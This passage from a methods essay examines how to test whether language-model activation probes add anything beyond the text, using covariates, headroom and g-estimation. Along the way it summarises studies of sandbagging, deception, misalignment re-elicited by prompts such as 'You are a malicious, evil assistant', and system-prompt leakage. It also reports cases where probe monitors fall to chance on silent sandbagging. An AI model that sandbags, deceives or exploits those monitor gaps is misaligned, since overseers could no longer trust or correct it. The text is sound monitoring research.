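The simplest option is a list of facts about the prompt, declared in advance, such as its length, its topic or the number of steps in a reference solution. These are easy to collect, and controlling for them usually leaves plenty of variation in the feature. Some outcomes can be predicted almost entirely from a single fact. Kazei trained probes to tell questions about events after the model's training cutoff from questions about earlier ones. The probe was right 98.2% of the time, but classifiers on simple features of the question reached 94.0% to 95.2%, because the year mentioned in a question nearly determines which group it belongs to. Kazei treats this result as a check on the data and not as evidence about the model's internals.

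Difficulty is much harder to capture in a list, because a list covers only the causes of error that the researcher thought of. Some causes don't look like difficulty. Kirin's six facts about each logic puzzle included which option was correct, because the activations turned out to contain this information. Kirin trained a probe to predict which option the model would choose. On 155 incorrect responses, the probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's own choice only 17%. Suppose a model makes more mistakes on puzzles whose answer is "Unknown". Activations that encode the correct option will then predict mistakes, even if they reflect nothing about how well the reasoning is going. Controlling for the correct option removes this association, but a monitor could not use this baseline because computing it requires the answer key.

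### Difficulty scores from people and other models

A difficulty score can cover causes that nobody listed, because it reflects how often others failed. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used human scores from item response theory, which estimates a question's difficulty from many people's right and wrong answers. Linear probes on activations from before the response predicted both these scores and the model's own success rate better than baselines using word frequencies or length. But difficulty for humans differed from difficulty for the model, and the gap grew as the model did more reasoning.

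Human scores are therefore a weak control for a reasoning model. They leave out difficulty that is specific to the model, some of which its activations encode. Using them will probably produce a positive increment, as any noisy measure of difficulty does, even if the feature has no effect on errors.

Other models' results may come closer to measuring which problems are hard for this model. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) predicts how well each of five candidate models will respond to a problem and how long the response will be. To relate a candidate's response length to difficulty, it measures difficulty by how often the other four candidates solved the problem. The difficulty score therefore uses none of the responses whose length it helps to explain. If the models are closely related, the same feature can still affect both the score and those responses. The score also misses anything that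 is hard for only one of the models.

A success rate is also more reliable when it is based on more attempts. Suppose every attempt at a given question has the same chance of success, and this chance is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. A success rate based on n attempts then has a reliability of n/(n + 2), which is 0.67 for four attempts and 0.91 for twenty. Four attempts are probably too few, because in Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations a control with a reliability of 0.8 still gave many false positives in large samples.

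### How much of the text to control for

Training a classifier on the text itself avoids having to list facts in advance. The classifier reads the tokens that the model has processed up to the site and predicts the outcome, and the researcher adds its prediction to the baseline. However, the more completely this prediction captures the text, the less the nested test can show. Write x for the text up to the site and Φ for the model's computation, which involves no randomness until the model samples a token:

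H = Φ(x), so Var(H | x) = 0

Controlling for all of x therefore removes overlap completely. Any remaining increment reflects only what the chosen family of predictors can extract from H but not from x, which is what V-information measures.

Controlling for only part of the text has a related limit. Suppose two questions have the same length, topic and number of steps, but the feature is strong for one and weak for the other. Some other difference in the text must explain this, since the text is the only input. For example, one question might ask about an obscure person. Comparing the two is fair only if that difference does not also cause errors independently of the feature, and obscurity probably does.

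Controlling for more facts about the prompt closes off some of these routes but also leaves less unexplained variation in the feature. If the covariates explain 90% of the feature's variance, the standard error of its coefficient is about three times as large as if they explained none, other things being equal. At 99%, it is ten times as large. A researcher can check how much of the variance the covariates explain by regressing the feature on them before looking at the outcome.

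### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A text classifier can also serve as a reference point for judging a probe's score. Garg, in a preprint, sets out a way to do this. The researcher chooses a target T and declares some restricted information O, which is part of the full input I. The floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from O, and the ceiling is the best that any could reach from I:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

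ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom = ceiling − floor

Var(T | O) is the variance left in T when O is known, and E averages it over cases. Because the activations are a function of I, no probe can beat the best predictor from I, so the ceiling limits every probe. A probe can fall below the floor, since the model may have discarded parts of O. Garg scores a probe by the share of the headroom it recovers:

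U = (R²(H) − floor) / headroom

A nested version replaces R²(H) with R²(O, H), so the numerator becomes the gain in R² from adding H to O. With ideal predictors and unlimited data, this version is at least U and at most 1. The difference between this version and U comes from information in O that the activations have lost.

Raw probe scores can mislead, as they did with scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. A probe predicted a measure of how precisely the data reveal a gene's activity, with an R² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. But sequencing depth alone, a technical property of each measurement, gave 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second. The probe recovered similar shares of the headroom above these baselines, 57% and 52%.

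Headroom shrinks when simple inputs predict the target almost completely, which raises the floor, or when the full input contains little information about the target, which lowers the ceiling. In Garg's simulated studies, the best achievable increment roughly halved. An exact calculation shows that most of the loss came from the ceiling, which fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09.

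### Four published claims against the text

Garg then applied the method to four well-known claims about what language models and similar networks represent. Except for the board game Othello, the floors came from classifiers trained on counts of words or short letter sequences in the input. In principle, these counts contain nearly all the information in the input. The floor therefore measures what a classifier can learn from the text using only the probe's training data, and the headroom is what the model adds through its earlier training or its computation.

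Nobody can estimate the ceiling for most of these claims, because locating a city from its name takes knowledge that the training data do not supply. Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which can only lower a positive U. A stronger text classifier would also lower U by raising the floor, so the shares below are approximate. Place scores are R² and the others are accuracy.

| Target | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
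|---|---|---|---|
| Location of world places (Llama-2-70B) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Location of US places (Llama-2-70B) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Location of New York City places (Llama-2-70B) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello board as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons (Llama-2-70B) | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
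| User's gender (Llama-2-Chat-13B) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| User's education (Llama-2-Chat-13B) | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

The claim that Llama-2 represents geography holds for the world and the United States. For New York City, the larger model's score is within the floor's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the smaller model's score of 0.22 is below it. Many of the New York names contain a borough or a number, so the spelling alone predicts much of the location.

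For Othello, where a move can flip the opponent's discs, the floor uses summaries of the moves that record who placed each disc but leave out the flips. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. A linear probe does worse than the floor when discs are labelled black or white, but better when they are labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. In a nested test, adding activations to the placement summary raised accuracy by 0.18 with the player-relative labels and changed it by −0.001 with the black and white labels.

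The share of headroom a probe recovers depends on the choice of floor. Knowing only the square and the move number gives an accuracy of 0.62, and adding the most recent moves raises it to 0.66. A nonlinear probe for black and white, with an accuracy of 0.89, recovers 72% of the headroom above the simplest summary but only 45% of the headroom above the placement summary.

In Garg's truth tests, wording alone predicted truth with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 when the training and test statements were of the same kind, such as which of two numbers is larger. A text classifier trained on those statements did no better than chance on Spanish–English translations, where the published probe still reached 0.97. Changing the material removed the help from wording while the probe kept working. A change of material can also go too far and reverse the wording cues. A text classifier trained on "larger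 than" statements scored 0.00 on "smaller than" ones, and Garg does not calculate a share of headroom in such cases.

The claim that the model represents its user can barely be tested with these conversations. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote them while playing users with a given age, gender, education or income level, so the text reveals the attribute by design. The published accuracies therefore neither establish nor rule out the claim.

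All four claims concern what the activations encode, not what the model uses, and Garg presents the method as a complement to interventions.

### Activations at the end of the prompt

A model's response cannot affect activations read at the last token of the prompt, because the model has not written anything yet. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, read activations there to study a problem with fine-tuning. Training a model on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this by putting an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example, so that the model shows the behaviour mainly when it sees that instruction.

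With no system prompt, Kwon and colleagues' inoculated 7-billion-parameter Qwen models gave misaligned responses 1.2% of the time on average. The malicious-assistant prompt raised this to 48.1%, and some less direct prompts also brought the behaviour back. To find out what makes a prompt an effective trigger, the researchers tested 18 system prompts. For each one, they measured how similar the activations at the last prompt token were to the average activations for the inoculated training examples. As a text-only comparison, they used a separate model to measure how similar the prompt was in meaning to the inoculation prompt.

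These are the rank correlations of each measure with how often a prompt brought the behaviour back. The capitals rows come from a second experiment, in which the trained behaviour was writing in capital letters:

| Behaviour and model size | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
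| Capitals, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Kwon and colleagues used different questions to read the activations and to measure the behaviour, so shared question content cannot explain the correlations. But the text baseline is weak because it measures how closely a prompt resembles the inoculation prompt, not what the prompt asks for. "Do not write in uppercase" is about the same subject as "You always capitalize your responses" but asks for the opposite, which may be why text similarity did so badly on capitals. A rating of how directly each prompt requests the behaviour would be just as clearly fixed before the feature acts, and probably much more predictive.

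The comparison is also between two separate predictors, so it doesn't show what the activations would add to a text baseline. Kwon and colleagues picked the layer with the highest correlation, and their sample of 18 prompts is small. For a single dataset of that size, a correlation of 0.67 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.87. They acknowledge that their results are correlational and do not show that the prompts act through the measured activations. Measuring activations before the model responds prevents the response from affecting them, but everything in the prompt that affects the behaviour can still affect the activations too.

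### Comparing answers to the same question

Because every sample from a prompt starts with the same activations at its last token, those activations can help to predict which questions the model will get wrong, but not which of several answers to one question is wrong. The variance of an outcome Y divides in the same way. With x now standing for the prompt alone,

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | x]) + E[Var(Y | x)]

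The first term is variation between prompts, and the second is variation between samples from the same prompt. Nothing fixed by the end of the prompt can explain the second term. Researchers can estimate the split by sampling each prompt repeatedly. *Scout Before You Route* does this for response length and reports, alongside its probe's R², the share of variance that lies between problems, which limits the R² that a probe at the end of the prompt could achieve.

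Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds the whole prompt fixed, including any unmeasured difficulty. The usual score is the share of such pairs in which the probe rates the right answer higher. The activations of two samples differ only once their sampled tokens differ, so two responses that begin with the same ten tokens have identical activations through the tenth. All later differences begin with a random draw, so differences between questions cannot confound them.

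A within-question comparison cannot test a feature that the question triggers before the response begins, because that feature has the same value in both responses. It also cannot separate a later feature from the words that produced it. If one response contains a false step, the probe may be detecting that step, which is already visible in the text. The comparison can use only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, which may be a small minority.

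### Predicting correctness before the answer in Ouro

In another preprint, Kirin tries most of these controls on one model, Ouro-RLTT. It is a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin sampled four answers to each of a set of logic puzzles that ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In earlier versions of the study, Kirin read activations up to the line where the model gives its final answer, and described the results as predictions made before the answer. On 680 puzzles, adding activations to a baseline of length and token probabilities raised its AUROC by 0.111 (interval 0.056 to 0.169).

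A later audit contradicted that description. Of 1,557 answers to 510 of the puzzles, 871 (56%) stated the correct conclusion before the final line, so the probe may have been recognizing an answer instead of predicting one. A parallel test on school mathematics problems had a less obvious flaw. If the correct number appeared before the final line, Kirin had cut the response just before its first appearance to keep it out of the text. Where the text ended therefore depended on the same number that decided whether the answer was correct.

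Kirin then ran an answer-free test on 599 new puzzles, using only the first 48 tokens of each response and dropping responses that had already stated an answer. To choose this cut without looking at the labels, Kirin took the longest one at which at least 75% of the training responses were still answer-free. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the log-probabilities of the same 48 tokens. But proof depth and prompt length alone reached 0.686, and neither was in the baseline. Kirin therefore collected a second set, the 1,164 harder puzzles mentioned earlier, and fixed the analysis in advance:

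| Puzzles and baseline | AUROC of baseline | With activations | Increment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, token log-probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set, token log-probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second set, log-probabilities and six facts about the puzzle | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| Second set, the same plus activations at the last prompt token | 0.709 | 0.758 | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |

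Under Kirin's plan, it is unclear whether there is a gain when the baseline includes the six facts. The test data contained only 59 wrong answers, and the result depends on how the software divides the puzzles for cross-validation. The interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random divisions.

The last row adds the model's state before it started writing, which may hold information about the puzzle that the six facts miss. This is a strong upstream control if the feature arises during the response, but a bad one if the puzzle itself triggers the feature, because the state could then contain it. The token log-probabilities, which appear in every row, are also downstream of a feature that the puzzle triggers.

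The within-question test gave a clearer result. In 73 pairs from 43 puzzles in the second set, the probe rated the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the log-probabilities and puzzle facts. Difficulty cannot explain this, but timing may. Across all 237 pairs in that set, the probe was right in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer came sooner and in 52% of the others. Kirin suggests the model may be hurrying towards a wrong answer. The timing of the final answer helps describe what the probe detects, but that answer comes after the probe's reading, so its timing would be a post-treatment covariate in a baseline.

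Any difference between two answers to the same puzzle comes from their sampled tokens, so a good enough classifier given only those tokens should find the same signal as the probe. A classifier using word and character frequencies in the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the 73 pairs, about as often as the probe.

Across puzzles, the result depended on the reader. In the first set, the probe scored 0.758 and the frequency classifier scored 0.641. Two fine-tuned language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeBERTa-v3-large, scored 0.552 and 0.770. The probe's lead therefore ranged from 0.206 to −0.012 with the same activations. DeBERTa's score was also sensitive to the labelling rule, falling to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each response by its first final answer instead of its last. In the second set, DeBERTa scored 0.701 and the probe 0.683.

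The within-question result has not yet been replicated on other problems or models. On 2,000 mathematics problems, the model was right so often that only 93 problems had both right and wrong answers, and the probe picked the right answer in 53% of the pairs. On a closely related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the probe did so in 57%. Both intervals include 50%, which is chance. So the evidence for a signal beyond difficulty comes from one model on one kind of puzzle, and much of that signal is also in the text.

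### An order for choosing covariates

For a test of what a feature contributes to behaviour, the choices depend on one another and are easiest to make in this order:

1. Fix the site and the earliest token at which the feature could appear. Look for covariates whose values were settled before that token.
2. Read a sample of the text up to the site. If it already states the answer, move the site earlier, without using the labels to decide where.
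3. List the facts about the prompt that could affect both the feature and the outcome, and put them in the baseline. Do this before looking at any probe scores, as Garg recommends.
4. Add a difficulty score from several unrelated models, with enough attempts per question to make it reliable. Add a human score if one exists, but don't rely on it alone.
5. Regress the feature on these covariates. If they explain nearly all of it, collect more varied prompts, or drop covariates that are unlikely to affect the outcome except through the feature.
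6. If the feature can only arise during the response, add the activations from the last prompt token and compare right and wrong answers to the same question. If the question itself could trigger the feature, do neither.
7. Train a text-only predictor on the same tokens and report its score separately, as a floor. If the floor leaves little headroom, test on material where the wording does not give the target away.
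8. If an important common cause still has no good measure, don't fill the gap with the model's outputs. Change the feature directly instead.

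## Handling earlier turns and chain-of-thought text

The user's first prompt is fixed before the model writes anything, but in a long conversation or chain of thought much of the later text comes from the model itself. Suppose an uncertainty feature makes a model hedge in its first answer. When the user sends another message, the model processes it together with that hedged answer, which may strengthen the feature again:

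feature in turn 1 → hedged answer → feature in turn 2 → final answer

The hedged answer, like the phrase "Let me double-check this" in the earlier example, is a mediator for the earlier site and may be a confounder for the later one. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they study treatments that change over time. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains that complications may lead doctors to change a patient's treatment, and that the patient's condition at one time can be both a result of earlier causes and a confounder of later ones. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls this intermediate confounding.

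Small differences in wording may change what a model does next. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, cut responses off after each sentence and had the model finish each truncated response many times. In one example, the model complied with a harmful request 70% of the time when its response began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time when it began "Alright, so I need to". The paper gives the number of restarts as 10 in one place and 30 in another, so the standard error of this difference is about 21 points with 10 restarts or 12 points with 30.

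Their steering experiment is much stronger evidence. At each step they sampled ten candidate sentences and kept the one that a probe rated most or least likely to lead to a given behaviour. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally preferred a smaller immediate reward to a larger later one in 46.2% of cases, and choosing sentences this way lowered the rate to 5.1% or raised it to 88.9%. The researchers never altered an activation directly, so the choice of sentences must have changed the behaviour. The effect was sometimes small. In gpt-oss-20b, the lowest rate of wealth-seeking answers they reached was 6.3%, compared with 7.7% normally.

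Earlier activations can also affect later turns without changing the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted the word "bread" into a model's response where it did not fit. In the next turn, the model called the word an accident. When they also added a representation of "bread" to the activations before the inserted word, the model accepted it as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so controlling for text would not have removed this effect.

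### A two-turn example

Let F1 and F2 be the strength of the uncertainty feature in turns 1 and 2, T the amount of hedging in the first answer, and Y how wrong the final answer is. U is how medical the topic is. As in the earlier example, the model's developers have trained it to hedge on medical questions, and it also makes more mistakes on them:

T = F1 + U

F2 = T + v

Y = F2 + U + n

F1, U, v and n are independent and have variance 1. Raising F2 by one unit raises Y by 1. Raising F1 by one unit also raises Y by 1 in total, entirely through T and then F2, so F1 has no effect when F2 is held fixed. A researcher who has not measured U could run several regressions:

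| Predictors of Y | Coefficient on F1 | Coefficient on F2 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1 | |
| F1 and T | −1 | |
| F2 | | 1.33 |
| F2 and T | | 1 |
| F1 and F2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| F1, F2 and T | −1 | 1 |

For the earlier feature, T should not be a control, because hedging is a collider between the feature and the topic. Controlling for it makes a harmful feature seem to protect against errors. The increase in R² does not reveal this mistake. T alone gives an R² of 0.643, and adding F1 raises it to 0.714, which looks like a modest positive contribution.

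The analysis of the later feature, F2, should control for T. Hedging raises F2 and is also a sign of a medical topic, so without this control the analysis would attribute to F2 some of the mistakes that medical topics cause.

Neither of the last two rows estimates both effects correctly. Leaving T out gives F2 a coefficient of 1.5 and F1 a coefficient of −0.5. Including T corrects F2's coefficient but makes F1's −1 instead of 0.

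### Sequential g-estimation

In *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016) criticize the practice of controlling for a variable on the causal path to see whether the original effect disappears. The nested test closely resembles this practice. They recommend instead estimating the controlled direct effect, the effect of a treatment when the mediator is set to the same value for every case. Their method, sequential g-estimation, comes from biostatistics. In the two-turn example, F1 is the treatment, F2 is the mediator, and T is the intermediate confounder.

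1. Regress Y on F1, T and F2, and keep only the coefficient on F2, which is 1.
2. Subtract F2's contribution from the outcome, which leaves Y − 1 × F2 = U + n. Regress this on F1 without T. The coefficient is 0, because F1 is unrelated to both U and n.

The method includes T where it is needed to separate F2 from U and drops it where it would connect F1 with U. Because the second regression treats the coefficient from the first as exact, its usual standard errors are wrong. Researchers can correct this by resampling the cases and repeating both steps each time.

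An equivalent method uses one final regression. The researcher first regresses T on F1 and keeps the remainder, T − F1, which equals U in this example. Regressing Y on F1, F2 and the remainder then gives coefficients of 0, 1 and 1. Unlike T, the remainder is not a consequence of F1, so controlling for it does no harm.

Sequential g-estimation depends on these assumptions:

- Nothing unmeasured affects both F1 and Y, once the researcher has controlled for covariates fixed before F1.
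- Nothing unmeasured affects both F2 and Y, once the researcher has also controlled for F1 and T.
- The effect of F2 on Y does not depend on T. (The version with the remainder can relax this by adding the product of F2 and the remainder to the regression.)
- The regressions have the right form, and F2 still varies among cases with the same F1 and T.

The assumption about F2 is the hardest to defend for a language model. F2 depends on v, which stands for anything other than the first answer's hedging that changes the feature in turn 2, such as the wording of the user's second message. If that wording also affects the final answer other than through F2, the method fails. For example, suppose Y also includes 0.5v. The method then gives F2 an effect of 1.5 and F1 a direct effect of −0.5, the same wrong answers as the regression without T. Acharya and colleagues therefore also provide a sensitivity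 analysis, which shows how the estimate changes with the amount of remaining confounding.

Noise in the probe can also create a false direct effect. If the probe measures F2 with added noise of variance 1, step 1 gives a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 1. Step 2 then removes only half of F2's contribution and estimates F1's direct effect as 0.5, although it is 0. Before reporting that an earlier feature acts independently of a later one, a researcher should check how reliably the probe measures the later one.

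### Probes that only reread the text

The influence can also run entirely from the text to the activations. If a model has written "I will get this one wrong on purpose", a probe on later tokens can detect the plan from that sentence. The probe's score will then predict the behaviour even if the activations contain nothing about the plan beyond what a reader could learn from the text.

In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, Boxo and colleagues tested how much probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias rely on text that gives the behaviour away. Depending on the set-up, this text included system prompts or chain-of-thought reasoning. Researchers routinely filter out such text when they evaluate monitors that read a model's output. When Boxo and colleagues did the same for probes, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points.

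They also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, probes reached an AUROC of 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging, the probes reached 0.51, compared with 0.89.

These drops are good evidence that a probe's high score on unfiltered text is a poor guide to how it will perform when a model leaves no written trace. They are weaker evidence that the probes relied only on text, for reasons that depend on what the filter removed. A system prompt that tells the model to sandbag is upstream of the feature. Leaving its tokens out of the probe's input stops the probe from detecting the instruction directly, although later activations can still carry information about it. Deleting the instruction from the model's own input is more drastic, because it removes the cause of the sandbagging.

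Chain-of-thought text is downstream of the internal feature under test. If an intention to sandbag leads the model to write about sandbagging, filtering out those sentences removes an effect of the intention along with the words. The intention might be present throughout but strongest in the activations at those sentences. A large drop in the probe's performance after filtering could therefore occur whether the probe detects the intention or only recognizes words.

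The specially trained models avoid the filter, but they may differ from prompted models in more than their text. A model trained to give wrong answers silently might have learned to do so without the internal state that a prompted model has when it sandbags. A probe would then find nothing because the state was missing. Even so, an AUROC of 0.51 is a serious warning for anyone hoping to catch silent sandbagging with such a probe.

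Training a probe at the end of the prompt, before the chain of thought begins, would help to separate these explanations. This probe should still predict the behaviour if the filter removed the effects of an existing intention, but not if the original probe only detected the reasoning. The comparison needs prompts that don't reveal the behaviour themselves, so it would not work when the system prompt requests sandbagging.

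Retraining the probe on filtered material is another useful check, because a drop in performance can come from the probe's training rather than from missing information. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 collapsed when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data restored the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles the probes had not seen. The information was therefore still present after the style changed, but the original probes had learned to detect it in a way that depended on style. Controlling for output entropy would not have revealed this problem, because removing entropy from the probe scores changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

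A drop far below chance needs another explanation. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes for malicious intent and found that removing highly predictive words from the prompts cut the AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe that had only lost its signal would score about 0.5, but this one almost always ranked harmless prompts as more malicious than malicious ones. The probe clearly depended on the words, but removing them must have left or created some other difference between the two kinds of prompt.

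A researcher can also give a text-only predictor exactly the text the model had processed, instead of filtering it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) does this for probes that predict later events in a story. The text predictors see the story only up to the character where the activation was taken, and they use the same training and test stories as the probes. Their inputs are 3,072-dimensional embeddings from a separate model, chosen to make the comparison with high-dimensional activations fairer. The probe has to beat two such predictors, one based on the whole text so far and one on an average over its parts. The paper presents a win as an advantage over those particular embeddings, not as proof that the text lacks the information.

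### Predicting a behaviour and detecting it

The examples used to train a probe may determine whether it depends on written evidence. Kortukov and colleagues distinguish prediction features, which represent a model's tendency to behave in some way later, from detection features, which respond to behaviour already present in the text. Steering methods usually rely on detection features, because researchers derive the features from finished responses with and without the behaviour.

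To compare prediction with detection, Kortukov and colleagues trained a prediction probe on activations at the end of every sentence in a response. They labelled each sentence with the share of continuations from that point that ended in the behaviour. They trained an otherwise identical detection probe only on the final answers. The study covered four reasoning models and six behaviours, including compliance with harmful requests, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in other text.

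Across the 24 combinations of model and behaviour, the prediction probe correctly judged whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases, and in over 70% for 20 of the combinations. The detection probe did significantly worse on the chain of thought. The gap narrowed towards the last third of the chain of thought and nearly vanished in the final answer, where the behaviour had already appeared.

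This pattern may explain some of the drops that Boxo and colleagues found. A probe trained where the behaviour is already visible will tend to learn signs of that behaviour. It may then fail when those signs are absent, even if the activations also contain information that could be used to predict the behaviour. Such a failure would be weak evidence about whether the model had an intention.

However, the evidence for two separate kinds of feature is weaker than the difference in scores suggests. Activations during reasoning may differ from those in final answers for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. A constant shift between them would make the detection probe's estimates too high or too low. This would worsen both of the study's measures, the average error in the probability and the accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5, even if the probe still ranked the cases well. Comparing AUROCs would show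 whether the probe had become worse at ranking the cases or only needed a different cut-off.

Features that predict behaviour can also come from the text. Each label is the probability of a behaviour given the prompt and the sentences so far, so it depends only on that text and the model's fixed weights. A sentence such as "I should probably refuse" makes a refusal easy to predict. Kortukov and colleagues compared their probe with random guesses and with the average probability, but not with a classifier that read the same sentences. Their results show that activations predict later behaviour, but not how much they improve on predictions from the text alone. The successful steering doesn't settle this either, because a text classifier might have chosen equally effective sentences.

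### Four ways to deal with sampled text

Each option below answers a different question. The last column gives the result in the two-turn example.

| Option | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the activations before the text begins | What is the earlier feature's total effect, including its effect through the text? | F1: 1 |
| Write the earlier turn oneself | What does that turn do to later behaviour? | T: 1 |
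| Reuse one text for all cases | Does the earlier feature have an effect that bypasses the text? | F1: 0 |
| Model the sequence | What does each feature contribute when the model writes its own text? | F2: 1; F1 with F2 held fixed: 0 |

**Reading before the text begins** is the simplest option. The researcher measures the feature at the last token of the prompt, controls for facts about the prompt, and leaves the text that follows out of the baseline. The result includes all the feature's later effects, but doesn't show which part of the later conversation mattered. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, make the same point about experiments with chatbots. Suppose researchers randomly assign a therapist and an internet troll to a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. The therapist calms the exchange, while the troll escalates it. Random assignment identifies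 the effect of meeting that chatbot, but not the effect of an uncivil conversation, because each person helped shape the conversation.

In *I've Decided to Leak* (2025), linear probes predicted, before a model generated its first token, whether it would reveal its system prompt. Their AUROC was at least 0.90 for every model tested, including on new system prompts and attacks. As in Kwon and colleagues' experiments, the signal could still come from the wording of the prompt.

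Other early signals are weaker. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that probes best predicted whether a model would emit a particular marker when applied just before its reasoning began. The best of ten probes there had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks, and its interval included chance on two of them. Later in the reasoning, scores fell to near chance on two benchmarks, but some probes reached about 0.70 on another. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) compared an activation probe with a behavioural baseline at nine points in the chain of thought. The probe's largest lead, 0.615 against 0.541, came after 50 tokens, when the baseline had little behaviour to draw on. The average lead was 0.035, and the overall test on 200 cases gave p = 0.063.

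If the signal appears only during the reasoning, a researcher can at least take the readings before the answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a preliminary test of this kind on 22 responses, with readings at the start, at three points on the way to the token that commits the model to its answer, and immediately before that token. None of these readings includes the words of the answer, but the later ones follow reasoning that may already imply it. Sion (2026) also points out in *Before the Choice* that a reading taken before the output may still come after the model has committed itself internally.

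If the researcher **writes the earlier turn** and chooses the amount of hedging at random, T no longer depends on F1 or U. Comparing final answers then gives T's true effect of 1, whereas regressing Y on T in natural conversations gives 1.5. F2 also gets its correct coefficient of 1, with or without T in the baseline. The design cannot measure F1's total effect because it removes the route by which F1 acts.

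Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, use a similar idea with people. They give some respondents, but not others, information about a possible mediator. This lets them identify a controlled direct effect under weaker assumptions than earlier methods required. A sycophancy study discussed later plants a verdict in the conversation for a similar reason.

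The main danger is that the model reacts to inserted text as somebody else's. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models recognize and react to their own generations. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of models returning to their own preference after researchers inserted the opposite one. In one case, the inserted text praised colour-coded folders, and the model continued, "Actually, I'd lean toward text labels". When the inserted text is in a past turn, the model tends to drift back without signalling disagreement. The feature in turn 2 might then respond to the unfamiliar text, so results from inserted turns may not carry over to turns the model would have produced. Using text that the same model wrote in another run reduces this risk, and leads to the swapping experiments discussed later.

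**Reusing one text for all cases** means putting the same response after different prompts and reading the activations at the same word each time. The words between the prompt and that point are identical, so any difference in the activations must come from the prompt, including any feature it triggered. Sion proves a simple version of this result for pairs of cases with opposite correct answers. A predictor that receives only inputs that are identical within each pair must give both cases the same answer, so it can be right at most half the time.

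Sion used such pairs to test whether activations contain information about where an unchosen option would have led. In an earlier version of the test, knowing the chosen option could be enough to work out the target by elimination. The new pairs kept the choice, the options and certain activations associated with them identical, but changed which unchosen option continued. The decoder was right 52.1% of the time (p = 0.18), which is not clear evidence that the activations contain this information. Even a clear success could have had another explanation, because the prompts in each pair had to differ in at least one rule and the activations might encode only that rule.

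Results from a fixed text also apply only to that text. A feature might influence what the model writes after a vague first answer but not after a firm one. The text may be a natural continuation of some prompts and very unlikely after others, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar text. A researcher can test several texts and keep those that the model gives a reasonable probability under every prompt.

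**Modelling the sequence** is the only one of these options that separates the contributions of earlier and later features in conversations the model wrote freely. It is also the most demanding, because a real turn has a tone, a topic, a length and particular claims, whereas T in the example was a single number. Fresh and Shin stress that a measured feature of a conversation usually varies together with features nobody measured. For instance, if answers that hedge more also contain more errors, and those errors affect both F2 and the final answer, controlling for a hedging score does not remove the confounding. A richer summary of the text removes more of it but, as with facts about the prompt, leaves less variation in the feature.

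Unlike an epidemiologist, a researcher studying a language model can estimate the effect of choosing one sentence over another without measuring U. Two continuations of the same text first diverge through a random draw, as two answers to the same question do, so the researcher can restart the model many times from each and compare the results, as Kortukov and colleagues did. This estimate includes the sentence's effect by every route, so finding the part that passes through F2 still requires the assumptions of sequential g-estimation or a direct change to the feature.

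## Using interventions when no suitable covariate exists

When the feature may have changed every available measure of difficulty, the researcher can set the feature directly instead of waiting for it to vary. If the runs that get this change are chosen at random, difficulty and all other earlier causes of error, including unmeasured ones, will be balanced on average between changed and unchanged runs. The difference in average outcome between the two groups then estimates the total effect without any adjustment.

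Language models allow an even closer comparison, because a researcher can run every prompt with and without the intervention. The two groups then contain the same prompts, and the only chance differences between them come from token sampling.

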